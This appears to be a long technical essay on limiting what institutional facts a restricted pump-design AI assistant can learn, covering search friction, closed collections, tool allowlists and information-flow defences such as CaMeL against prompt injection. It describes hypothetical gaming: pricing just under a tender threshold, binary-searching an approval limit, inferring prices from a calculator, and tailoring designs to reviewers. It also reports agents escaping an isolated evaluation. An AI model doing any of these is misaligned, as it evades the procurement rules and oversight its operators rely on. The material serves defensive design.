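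In one version of the Yandex model, adding documents that did not contain the answer lowered scores by 30% to 40% compared with adding none. Training on examples that included such documents reduced the drop to about 10%.

Trained knowledge also contains errors. Yandex included legal codes in its training data, but its model correctly answered only 49.6% of a set of law questions from memory. This was the best score of six models, on questions that experts had written to target models' mistakes. An ordinary model relying on its memory of procurement law might therefore do worse than a restricted model given the statute.

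Developers can also start teaching a model to search at the beginning of its training. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) inserted search queries and their results into ordinary web documents, at points where a search might help predict the next words. They trained models to write the queries and continue the documents, but not to reproduce the search results. The scores below are averages over four tests of single facts and four that require combining facts. SmolLM3-3B, an ordinary model, took about 6,700 times as much computing power to train as the smallest search model.

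| Model | Single facts | Combined facts | All eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-trained, 400 million parameters, search off | 8.1% | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| Search-trained, 400 million parameters, search on | 36.9% | 12.7% | 24.8% |
| Search-trained, 3.3 billion parameters, search on | 47.7% | 16.5% | 32.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B, no search | 31.8% | 15.4% | 23.6% |

Search made up for the small model's lack of stored facts when a question needed only one fact. On questions that combined facts, the small model did worse than SmolLM3-3B, even though it could search twice. After the models were further trained as assistants, a second search raised the scores of those with at least 400 million parameters by only about 1.5 points. A restricted system may similarly be able to find each rule in a purchasing process before it can work out how the rules interact, though the models tested are far weaker than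 current agents.

Early search training helped less once Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned both search-trained and conventional models on many examples of searching. At 3.3 billion parameters, the search-trained model's lead over a conventional model trained with the same computing power fell from 8.1 points to 2.5, although the researchers also changed how they graded the answers. A developer can therefore add much of the search skill through later fine-tuning.

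The search-trained models recalled fewer facts without documents and followed supplied evidence more closely, even when it was false. A developer who wants a model to store few facts might welcome the weaker recall, but the same training would also make an assistant more likely to accept whatever it read about, for example, a budget committee.

None of these tests shows whether a model would notice that it needed a fact, because the researchers started the first search themselves by inserting the marker that opens a query. In the training documents, queries mostly came before specific details such as names and dates. An assistant trained this way might search when a sentence needs an approver's name, but fail to search when a price requires an approval that nobody has mentioned.

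### Two hundred facts for one project

Suppose the pump-design assistant needs 200 institutional facts to plan new pumps at Mill Lane, including approval limits, licence conditions and the notice required to close a road. At the November 2026 rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, and each web search costs one cent. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens long. If the assistant finds each fact with one search and one page, and writes 200 tokens in the process, a fact costs

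1.0 cent to search + 1.0 cent to read + 0.4 cents to write = 2.4 cents

All 200 facts cost $4.80. This leaves out the model's instructions and private reasoning, which could raise the bill several times over.

The calculation also assumes that the software clears the context after each look-up. If the assistant keeps everything it has read, each new look-up makes it process all the earlier ones again:

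2,700 tokens × (200 × 199 ÷ 2) ≈ 53.7 million tokens

At full price, this rereading would bring the total to about $220. Providers offer a discount, known as caching, on text the model has processed recently, which brings the total down to about $16. The pages and notes would then fill 540,000 tokens, a little over half of the million Opus 5.5 can take. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a similar limit of 1,050,000.

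The assistant could instead save each fact as a 50-token note. The whole list would take up 10,000 tokens, or 1% of the context, and cost four cents to read. The table shows the cost if the project takes 20 sessions and each one uses every fact.

| Method | First session | Each later session | Twenty sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up every fact separately in each session | $4.84 | $4.84 | $96.80 |
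| Repeat the research in one long context, with caching | About $16 | About $16 | About $325 |
| Look up every fact once and save the list | $4.84 | $0.04 | $5.60 |

All of these sums are small compared with the price of a £48,000 pump. The time is also manageable. If each look-up takes five seconds, 200 take about 17 minutes in sequence, or less than a minute if 20 agents share the work.

Fine-tuning the facts into the weights would save even the four cents, but utilities that use leading commercial models may not be able to do it. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list for November 2026, shows fine-tuning as closed to new users. The listed training price for GPT-4.1, an older model, is $25 per million tokens, so one pass over the list would cost 25 cents. One pass probably wouldn't be enough, and the utility would have to retrain the model whenever an approver left.

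Errors are probably a more serious problem than expense. In the customs-law test, the best score on single rules with retrieved passages was about 94%. At that rate, roughly 12 of the 200 facts would be wrong. Even if each fact were 99% likely to be right and errors were independent, the chance of getting all 200 right would be 13%. A pump plan can still work with a few minor errors, but a mistake about the licence could stop the work. Any mistake in the saved list would also recur in every session, whereas a fresh search might correct it.

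### Whether friction is a safeguard

A developer might hope that having to look up institutional facts will discourage a system from using them, or help people notice when it does. An assistant that learned in training that purchases above £50,000 go to tender could price a pump at £49,000 to avoid a tender, and leave no sign of where the figure came from. If it had to look up the threshold, a log might show a search for tender rules just before the price fell.

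The operator can also limit or refuse a search. Anthropic counts web searches in the usage record it returns with each response and limits how many requests a customer can make. The operator's own software could save the queries and enforce a stricter limit. At ten searches a day, the 200 facts would take 20 days to collect. If the operator also wiped the assistant's memory every night, the assistant would never have more than ten of them at once. The operator can't restrict a fact in the weights this way, because recalling it doesn't require a request that software could block.

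These controls apply only when the assistant fetches a fact. Once it has saved the tender threshold, it can apply it to every later design without another search. The log may also not show when the assistant first learned a fact, since a search for a pump's failure history may return a news story about the budget. Reviewers also have to read the log, and if 50 assistants each made 200 searches a day, they would have 10,000 entries to check daily.

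Falling prices have made cost less of a deterrent to supplying knowledge at runtime. In September 2026, Anthropic cut the price of rereading text that a model has already processed by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In November, the price of its most capable generally available model fell from $10 to $8 per million tokens read, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Prices for the cheapest models have fallen further. Anthropic charged $1 per million tokens read for Claude Haiku 4.5, but charges 10 cents for Haiku 5.5 when prompts are no longer than 100,000 tokens.

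With Haiku 5.5, the 200 look-ups would cost $2.07, of which $2 would be the search fee. An operator could therefore keep fetching expensive by adding a charge to each search, regardless of model prices. But a utility that pays thousands for a pump would hardly notice a few extra dollars, and the charge would also apply to searches for seal failures.

Sharing reduces the cost further:

cost per session = cost of the search ÷ (number of assistants × sessions each) + cost of reading the list

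If ten assistants use the same list for 20 sessions each, the original $4.80 comes to 2.4 cents per session, plus four cents for reading. National procurement rules are easy to share because they apply to many utilities, but the name of the person who approves pumps at Mill Lane is useful mainly to assistants working for that utility. A search limit for each assistant would not limit what the group learns, because ten assistants could collect 20 facts each and combine their notes. The operator would have to limit the whole group or keep the assistants from sharing.

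A strict limit could make the problem worse. The harder it is to look something up, the more reason the engineers have to put it in a permanent file for the assistant, where it would stay available after the search logs were gone.

### Tasks where friction would matter

| Task | Effect of friction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Price one pump just below a tender threshold | Very small | One search supplies the rule |
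| Complete the same licence application for 30 stations | Small after the first | The assistant can reuse its notes |
| Answer an approver's unexpected objection during a call | Large | There may be no time to search |
| Time an order to match the money left in the budget | Large if the figure changes often | Saved figures soon go out of date |
| Coordinate approvals from several agencies | Large at first | The assistant needs many facts and may not know which agencies to ask about |

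The friction of looking facts up is most useful when a task requires many facts, when those facts change quickly, or when the system has to find one fact before it can look for the next. It gives people more time to notice what the system is doing and more searches that could reveal it. A large team of capable agents could shorten that time considerably.

Friction does much less to stop a system from tailoring its work to its reviewers. To do that, the system might need to know only a price limit and one approver's usual objections, and both could stay the same for a year.

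## Closed document collections and approved tools

An assistant that learns an approver's usual objections from one search can use them for a year, so a developer may prefer to keep the assistant from finding them at all. The developer can restrict its searches to a collection of documents that omits those objections and limit its tool calls to a short allowlist.

### Building the assistant

The first step is to choose sources. The pump-design assistant might need journal papers on impellers, test reports and tables of material properties, but not trade magazines or council minutes. Software then cleans each document and builds the search index. The developer freezes the index and records its digital fingerprint so anyone can later check whether it has changed.

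A fixed document collection can still contain plenty of information about institutions. *CORE* (2026) tested search agents on three such collections: 100,195 web documents, a 2023 snapshot of English Wikipedia, and 553 million documents from a general web collection. An assistant confined to any one of these could probably find many documents about councils and tenders.

The software that carries out the model's requests also has to block network access to every source not on the allowlist, because telling the model which sources to use has little effect. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant built to answer the Icelandic public's questions about the European Union. When its instructions listed preferred websites, 21% of its citations went to those sites, compared with 12% without the list.

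The allowlist must also cover what the model reads, not just what it may cite. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark on finding papers that inspire new research, counted a web-search result only if its address or title identified it as a paper, but the agent still saw the other results. That is fine for scoring a benchmark, but it would still let the pump-design assistant read a news story about a budget.

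A developer has to test a restriction as well as declare it. In August 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation had communicated with one another and reached outside systems (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Each tool needs a definition of what it accepts and returns. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) describes two strictly defined tools. The search tool accepts a query and the number of results to return, up to 20, and returns each document's title, web address, date and a 100-character snippet. The reading tool accepts only an address that the search tool has already returned in the same run, and it opens a stored copy of the page. The researchers switched off the tools that fetch live pages and files,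 so an agent can't reach a new page by guessing its address.

Even these outputs would tell a domain-restricted system too much, since a web address often names the ministry or company that published the page. The pump-design assistant could work with document numbers:

| Tool | What it accepts | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Search | An engineering question | Up to ten passages, each with a document number |
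| Read | A document number from an earlier search | The cleaned text |
| Pump performance | Flow, head and shaft speed, as numbers | Efficiency and power |
| Stress check | A shape file and a material from a fixed list | The highest stress and its location |

A tool that opens any web address, or runs any code on a computer with a network connection, would restore the assistant's access to the rest of the web.

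Finally, someone has to approve changes. An engineer who needs a document today has an incentive to approve it without checking, so the approver should probably be someone else, and should read the cleaned text as well as the title. Tools need the same review, because a calculator's supplier could add a price to its output in a routine update. But a collection that never changes can go out of date. The Icelandic assistant's collection consisted of about 670 articles that experts wrote between 2011 and 2013, and reviewers marked some of them as out of date.

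### Scientific assistants with bounded collections

Developers of scientific assistants already restrict them to chosen collections, though they do this to improve accuracy rather than to limit what the assistants know. OpenScholar, which searches about 45 million papers, cites sources about as accurately as human experts do, according to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026). In the same experiments, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, invented citations 78% to 90% of the time.

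A model limited to a few approved tools still seems to have room to plan. PaperQA, from the research nonprofit FutureHouse, began with three tools, which search for papers, gather evidence from them and write an answer. FutureHouse found that PaperQA's successor, PaperQA2, answered more questions correctly when the model chose the order of these tools than when the order was fixed.

PaperQA2 could follow citations from one paper to another. *Aviary* (2024) describes a version for training agents that had a fixed local index and no citation tool. A curator would want the same limits, because following citations soon leads to papers nobody has checked. Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2* package can also answer from a user's own PDFs, Office documents and source code.

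The latest version gives the agent more access. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads text, figures and tables from over 150 million papers and patents, and decides when to inspect a document and when to stop. The paper reports accuracy gains of 15% to 45% over PaperQA2. White and colleagues also tell the model whether a journal is predatory (taking authors' fees without proper review), which country a patent comes from, and whether a journal has retracted a paper. Without this information, models tend to treat every source as reliable.

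White and colleagues supply these facts about institutions because they improve the answers. In a restricted design, separate software could use the same facts to decide which papers enter the collection, without passing the facts to the design model. The model would then have to treat every paper as equally reliable, including the weaker ones that got through.

All these assistants run on ordinary models, so limiting them to a closed collection doesn't remove what the models learned about institutions in training. *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education* reports a control for trained knowledge, in which researchers gave Google's NotebookLM, which answers from uploaded documents, 16 study guides in one condition and a blank page in the other. Anything NotebookLM gets right with the blank page must come from somewhere other than the documents.

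### How much usefulness the restriction costs

Einarsson and colleagues had their assistant answer 287 questions twice, once from the curated articles and once from the open web. Five reviewers with a background in European affairs checked most of the answers. They judged that the answer addressed the question in 91.5% of reviews of the web version and 48.5% of reviews of the curated version. When the collection lacked the material, the answer usually included a statement to that effect.

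Among answers that addressed the question, the curated version did at least as well as the web version. Reviewers rated 89% of the curated version's answers factually accurate, against 85% for the web version, a difference that was not statistically significant. They considered 87% of the curated answers fit to publish with minor edits, against 72% of the web answers. They also objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers, mostly because they did not trust it.

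In a biology test, a model answered more questions correctly when it searched a bounded collection than when it searched the web. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes an assistant from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory that searches Europe PMC, a public library with 11.9 million full-text articles. With this assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly answered 78.9% of a set of difficult questions about research papers, compared with 70.3% using ordinary web search and 17.6% from memory.

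The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the biology researchers kept only the 91 questions whose full source paper was in the library. If the library version scored zero on questions whose paper was missing, and the web score stayed the same, the library would need to hold the right paper for 89% of questions to match the web (70.3 ÷ 78.9 = 0.89). The loss of usefulness therefore depends mainly on how often the collection contains the answer.

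Old documents might hurt a pump-design assistant less than they hurt the Icelandic one, because the physics of impellers has hardly changed since 2013, whereas Iceland's debate about the EU has changed a great deal. But the pump assistant would do badly on questions about which pumps are on sale this year. The Europe PMC assistant avoids this problem by searching the live library, so it can read new papers as soon as the library adds them, without anyone approving them first.

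Open search also has weaknesses. On *InfoMosaic-Bench* (2025), whose questions need facts from several specialised sources, agents with only a web-search tool got no more than 38.2% right. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) asked models about figures in biology papers. Models were most accurate when given the figure, less accurate when given the whole paper, and least accurate when given neither. An engineer who gives the assistant the right paper may therefore get a better answer than one who lets it search everywhere.

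A closed collection can mislead when a search finds nothing. *ScholarStack* (2026), a system for organising research papers, can check whether an idea is new, but only against the papers it has. The pump-design assistant could find no report of a seal failing in sandy water and recommend that seal, because the only report was in a trade magazine that the developer had excluded.

### What one pump paper contains

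Choosing documents by topic leaves a surprising amount of information about institutions in the collection. *Open-access smart blood pump platform for controlling extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (Glomp, Cortelli and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build a cheap console for the pumps that move a patient's blood through an artificial lung. It's an ordinary engineering paper, with wiring instructions and curves of pressure against flow, and a filter for papers on centrifugal pumps would probably accept it.

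The *EMBL AI Librarian* software keeps the abstract and main text of each paper and discards the references and other material at the front and back. The table shows what this would remove from the blood-pump paper.

| Part of the paper | Institutional content | Would the software remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Author details | A university and its medical centre, with addresses | Yes |
| Introduction | Treatment costs a US hospital $4,584 to $11,524 per patient per day, and staff can account for up to 80% of the cost | No |
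| Introduction | A clinical console can cost over $40,000 | No |
| Parts list | A seller and a price for each part, $166.13 in total | Not if it keeps tables |
| Test methods | A published testing standard, and the name of the slaughterhouse that supplied the blood | No |
| Ethics statement | The work used no human or animal subjects | Perhaps not, because it follows directly on the conclusions |
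| Competing interests | One author's research contract with a medical company, and another's stake in a different company | Yes |

The introduction would worry a developer most. Glomp and colleagues explain that the treatment uses so many resources that hospitals have to select patients carefully, and that this led to potentially preventable deaths at the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic. From that paragraph, a model with no training on institutions could learn that organisations ration what they don't have enough of and that somebody decides who goes without. Drexler worried about a system inferring this sort of thing from scattered hints, but the introduction states most of it directly.

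Funders are easier to remove, because they usually appear in the acknowledgements. For example, the acknowledgements in the paper on the Europe PMC assistant list the Wellcome charity and the European Research Council, with a grant number. The assistant's software would discard that section.

Technical writing often includes the names of suppliers. *Tensile and Structural Performance of Annealed 3D-Printed Polymer Composite Impellers* (Błoński, Romanik and colleagues, 2025) names the maker of nearly every machine used, with its town and country. One maker's name begins with "VEB", which indicates a state-owned enterprise in East Germany, and another ends with "Sp. z o.o.", which indicates a Polish limited company. A model that read enough methods sections might learn that types of company differ by country.

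Build instructions can also cover trade. *The Enactive Torch*, a paper on a device that helps people sense their surroundings, lists nine suppliers, gives delivery times to Japan of one to four weeks, and mentions that tariffs caused no delays.

Removing the names may not be enough. *Multi-factor orthogonal optimization and experimental performance study of flow passages*, a paper on a water pump, lists its pressure gauge only as "EJA110A", but anyone with a catalogue can trace that code to the manufacturer. The paper also states that its measurements meet Grade 1 of ISO 9906, one of the standards in the Mill Lane pump request. An engineer needs that statement to judge how far to trust the results, but it also shows that an outside body sets grades.

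### Removing documents, removing passages or rewriting them

The simplest way to clean a collection is to remove every document that contains institutional content, but this would leave mostly theory and computer simulations, because papers with experiments name instruments, suppliers and standards. The assistant would then know little about how real pumps behave beyond what theory predicts. A looser rule would keep more experimental papers, but also more institutional content, such as prices.

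Removing passages keeps more of the engineering, but useful details often share a line with unwanted ones. If software deleted the parts list from the blood-pump paper, it would remove the prices and also the dimensions of the magnetic disc that drives the pump.

Passages that the software misses matter more in a searchable collection than in training data. Suppose a supplier's name appears in 500 passages and the software overlooks 1% of them at random. About five would remain, and the chance that at least one does is

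1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

A model might learn nothing from five mentions among billions of words of training data, but a search of a document collection can find the one that matters. To reduce the chance that any such passage remains in the collection to 1%, the software that removes them could miss only about one in 50,000.

Rewriting keeps the most engineering content. A model could replace company names with labels such as "pump A" and turn a complaint about cost into a preference for fewer parts. The tests on company transcripts showed that paraphrasing also hides identities better than masking names does. In the blood-pump paper, labels would preserve the finding that the console suited one manufacturer's pump better than two others, but an engineer would need a key to the labels to know which pump to buy.

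But rewriting can introduce errors or make existing ones harder to catch. Glomp and colleagues give the width of their tubing as ⅜ inch (0.019 metres), but the metric figure is twice what it should be. A reader who sees both figures can spot the error. A model rewriting the paper might remove the figure in inches because it suggests an American laboratory, and the assistant would then specify tubing twice as wide. A check that every number in the new text also appears in the original would not catch this.

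A rewriting model can also remove too much. Glomp and colleagues cite the testing standard for blood damage by number and describe only part of the procedure. A model that deletes the number can't replace it with the rest of the procedure unless somebody supplies it.

No published study appears to have compared the three methods on engineering papers. For a few hundred documents, a developer could have an engineer compare each rewritten paper with the original. With millions, the developer could check only a sample, which would reveal common mistakes but would be likely to miss a single passage that names an approver.

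### Why approved tools leak too

Even a perfectly clean collection would not help much if the tools supplied what the documents left out. A parts catalogue has to identify parts, and it usually also gives their makers, prices and delivery times. Deleting the makers' names helps only a little if each maker has its own numbering system, because the part numbers can still reveal the maker. ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent built on GPT-4, had tools for looking up a molecule's price and checking whether it was patented. A chemist would want both tools, but a domain-restricted system would learn about markets and law from them.

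An AI system can infer pricing rules from the figures a cost calculator returns. Suppose the pump-design assistant asks for the cost of two iron castings and gets £900 for one of 40 kilograms and £1,200 for one of 60. If the cost rises linearly with weight, iron castings cost £15 per kilogram plus a fixed charge of £300, so a 100-kilogram casting should cost £1,800. If the calculator returns £1,620, the assistant has found something like a bulk discount, and a few more requests would show where it starts.

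Hiding the prices only partly solves the problem. If the calculator replied only "affordable" or "too expensive", the assistant could still find the spending limit by binary search, as it could with a committee's approvals, and a calculator can answer ten requests a second. Even a list of permitted materials reveals something about the budget, because it leaves out the alloys that the utility won't pay for.

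Tools limited to physics reveal much less about institutions. A program that calculates a pump's efficiency from flow, head and shaft speed would give the same answer whoever owned the pump. But an assistant with only such tools could not tell whether a design would cost £20,000 or £200,000.

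## Controlling which tool outputs reach the model

A utility could have software price the assistant's designs without showing the assistant the prices. An allowlist can't do this because it only determines whether the assistant may use a tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares this kind of control to a yes-or-no gate. Information-flow control tracks the data a tool returns and restricts where each piece may go next.

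### Labels and noninterference

Dorothy Denning of Purdue University set out the basic method in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Every file, variable and user gets a label, and A → B means that information labelled A may flow to places labelled B. When a program combines data with different labels, the result gets their join, written A ⊕ B, which is the least restrictive label that both may flow to. If a program computes a value from a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the rule is

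label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b)

Denning showed that, under mild assumptions, labels with these rules form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join. If every step of a program obeys the rule, the whole sequence does too, so software can check one step at a time.

The pump-design assistant might need only two labels, "engineering" and "institutional". Engineering data may flow to institutional places, such as a purchase order, but not the other way around. If a program divides a pump's price by its power, the result is institutional because the price is.

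Information can also flow without being copied. Suppose a flag starts at 0 and a program runs "if the committee refused, set the flag to 1". Anyone who then reads the flag learns the committee's decision, even if the flag is still 0. Denning called this an implicit flow and required the flag's label to account for the condition. Denning's model leaves out covert channels, such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is.

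Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference, a property that such rules can aim for. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other later sees. For the design model, let e be the engineering inputs, let s and s′ be any two sets of institutional inputs, and let V be everything that reaches the model. Noninterference then requires

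V(e, s) = V(e, s′) for every e, s and s′

In words, changing the institutional inputs must not change anything the design model receives. The system would fail this requirement if lowering the committee's limit from £50,000 to £20,000 changed even one character of one reply. When parts of the system behave randomly, as language models do, the two sides must have the same probability distribution.

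The guarantee depends on accurate labels. If an engineer writes "under £48,000" in a request and the software labels the request as engineering, the price reaches the design model and the system still satisfies the definition. That request would fail davidad's criterion, whatever its label.

### How agent designs hide values from a planner

Developers of AI agents have taken up these ideas to stop prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains instructions that an agent follows by mistake. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as "$email-summary-1",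 which the privileged model can use without seeing the answers themselves.

An email can't add new actions to such a system, but it can still supply a false value. If the quarantined model looks up Bob's address in some meeting notes, a hidden instruction in the notes could make it return an attacker's address. CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, prevents this by tracking where every value came from, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Two of CaMeL's designers, Ilia Shumailov and Jamie Hayes, had earlier argued in *UnUnlearning* for filtering a model's inputs.

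Suppose an engineer asks a CaMeL-style agent to find out when a casting can arrive and to email the answer to the site manager. The privileged model, or planner, reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a complete program before any tool has run:

```
quote = get_quote(part="C4")
days  = reader("Days until delivery?", quote, type=whole_number)
send_email(to="site manager", body=days)
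```

The software then carries out the program as follows:

1. It fetches the supplier's quote and stores it as "quote". The planner chose that name but never sees the contents.
2. It gives the quote and the question to the quarantined reader, which must answer with a whole number.
3. It labels "days" as supplier data, because the number came from the quote.
4. Before sending the email, it checks the labels against a policy. Supplier data might be allowed in the body of an email, for example, but not as the recipient's address.

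*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's policies as Python functions that inspect a call and its arguments, then allow or deny the call and give a reason.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planner choose one step at a time. The software shows the planner a tool's result if the result's label is no more restrictive than the label of the planner's context. Otherwise, it hides the result in a variable. The planner may open the variable, but the planner's context then takes on the variable's label, and the software can block actions that require a trusted context.

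The FIDES planner can also request a typed output from the reader, such as a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a list. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer from a source whose free text it would block.

### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial tasks, such as finding which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In some cases, an agent couldn't find the requested records and returned those of a nearby machine or period, and the program continued without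 detecting the substitution.

On a separate set of office tasks, CaMeL cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition.

CaMeL works less well when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner has to anticipate everything that might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for office tasks with ordinary tools. The paper's version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) compared that version with its own design, SA-CUA, which shows the planner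 the parts of the screen that outsiders can't write to. The table covers 65 tasks with a planted attack.

| Planner | Protection | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | 95.4% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | CaMeL for computer use | 18.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 86.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 98.5% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | CaMeL for computer use | 27.7% | 0% |
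| GPT-5.6 Luna | SA-CUA | 81.5% | 0% |

SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching. The CaMeL version used a fifth as many as the unprotected agent, but the tasks it completed were mostly of a few types.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent FIDES results, measuring how many office tasks an agent could finish without asking a person for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the planner, FIDES finished 50.1% of the tasks this way, and Prudentia, a version that gives the planner information about the labels and policies, finished 59.1%. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%. No attack can succeed in this set-up as long as people reject the harmful actions they are asked to approve.

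Stronger models are now available, and the CaMeL results suggest their task completion would drop less. For a domain-restricted system, the completion figures matter more than the attack figures, because an agent has to work around hidden tool outputs whatever the reason for hiding them.

### When the model itself must not learn

*SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection that information-flow control can provide. Confidentiality rules keep sensitive data from anyone without permission to see it, and integrity rules keep untrustworthy data from influencing important actions. CaMeL and FIDES are meant to keep hostile text from steering an agent and private data from leaving it. The planner is trusted in both designs, whereas in a domain-restricted system the design model is the party without permission to see sensitive data.

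When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, the software hid values from the planner only because they were untrusted, regardless of whether they were confidential. With the same settings, the utility's own signed minutes would count as trusted and go straight into the planner's context, even if they were confidential.

| Part of the design | Use against prompt injection | Use for withholding institutional knowledge |
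|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables | Hold untrusted text | Can hold prices and approvals in the same way |
| Label checks | Run before consequential actions | Must also run before any text reaches the design model |
| Labels | Depend mainly on who could have written the data | Must depend on what the data reveals |
| The engineer's request | Trusted, so the planner reads all of it | Needs labelling and cleaning |
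| Tool descriptions | Trusted, and more detail helps the planner | Can reveal institutions through the names of fields |
| Opening a variable | Allowed, with limits on later actions | Forbidden, because limiting actions doesn't undo learning |

The labels need the most work. Software can often tell who wrote an email, but a trusted engineer's vibration report may also contain an invoice number and a complaint about the budget. A cautious rule can also hide much of the trusted content. SA-CUA masks everything on the screen by default, then a language model proposes which parts to reveal after seeing the layout with the text removed. On 160 hand-labelled screens, it revealed no free text that an outsider could have written, but it also hid 62% to 77% of the trusted elements, depending on the model.

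SA-CUA also has an option to reveal prices, dates, durations and reference numbers to the model, because text in such a narrow format can't contain an instruction. This would be a mistake in a domain-restricted system, since these are some of the most informative things an institution produces. For example, a price of £49,900 could help the system find a £50,000 limit.

Tool descriptions can reveal facts about an institution even if the design model never sees the values a tool returns. A CaMeL planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to expand the descriptions with a full list of the fields each tool returns. The design model would learn from fields called "approver" and "tender reference" that purchases have approvers and tenders. The developer could rename them "field 7" and "field 8", but the planner would then have little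 information about how to use them.

For this reason, the design model probably shouldn't be the planner. A separate coordinator with knowledge of institutions could handle purchasing and send the design model only physical requirements.

Hiding the values is not enough to protect Kumar and Garrabrant's audit. A program could submit a steel impeller, then bronze, then plastic, and stop when the committee accepted one. The final design would then suit the committee's preferences even though no model had learned them. Foerster and colleagues describe a related attack, branch steering, in which false information on the screen sends a program down a branch that the planner had already written. Denning's rule for implicit flows would at least mark the chosen impeller as institutional, so an auditor would know that approvals had influenced the choice.

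### Three answers from a procurement tool

Suppose the design model needs to know whether the utility can obtain a casting. The developer gives it a tool that accepts a part number and returns only "available", "delayed" or "unavailable". A reply with three possible values carries at most

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits

so 1,000 calls carry at most about 1,600 bits. The limit holds whatever the supplier wrote and however cleverly the design model chooses its questions. It is an upper limit, which the tool would reach only if all three answers were equally likely and no answer helped to predict another. If 90% of parts are available, 8% delayed and 2% unavailable, a reply carries 0.54 bits on average, and 1,000 replies carry at most about 540.

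A free-text reply can carry far more. With 95 printable characters to choose from, a reply of 500 characters can carry

500 × log₂ 95 ≈ 3,285 bits

which is twice the limit for 1,000 typed replies. Ordinary English is predictable and carries perhaps one bit per character, so a typical letter of that length might contain 500 bits.

| Reply | Most it can carry in one call | Most it can carry in 1,000 calls |
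|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 1,000 bits |
| Available, delayed or unavailable | 1.6 bits | About 1,600 bits |
| Whole number of days from 0 to 255 | 8 bits | 8,000 bits |
| Free text, 500 characters | 3,285 bits | About 3.3 million bits |

But 1,600 bits still matter, since ten were enough to find the committee's approval limit. Because the design model can combine answers, a typed reply protects the institution much less against a year of questions than against a single question.

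Defences against prompt injection can largely ignore this problem. Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes-or-no answer is unlikely to deliver an attack, so a policy may let the planner see it. Seip and colleagues object that one bit can be enough to make a planner take the wrong branch. For a model that must not learn, the concern is the total information it receives across calls. The software could limit the number of bits it reveals for each project and stop answering once the limit is reached. A limit of 100 bits would cover 63 calls. But the model would then have to treat the remaining castings as unknown, which could lead it to design without a part that is in stock.

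A better safeguard is to control what information determines which of the three words the tool returns. If "unavailable" means only that no foundry makes the part, the model can learn a good deal about foundries from 1,000 replies but nothing about the finance committee. If the word also covers parts that the committee refused to buy, the same tool leaks the committee's decisions. Both versions return the same number of bits, so the developer has to examine how the software chooses each word.

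### Declassification, errors, timing and the choice of tools

The three-word reply is a declassification, because the supplier's records are institutional and the software deliberately releases a little of what they contain. *Agent libOS* (2026) sorts the rules for such releases by what they release, who may release it, where and when. For the procurement tool, a rule might let the purchasing manager's software release one of three words, only to the design model and only once per part per month. *Agent libOS* ties each permission to a particular recipient and piece of data and lets the agent use it only once, so the agent can't reuse an old permission to send something else.

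Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because the right decision depends so much on the situation. Instead, people approve individual actions. This suits an agent that needs to send a private file, but it works badly when information must be kept from a model, because each approval or refusal can itself give the model information.

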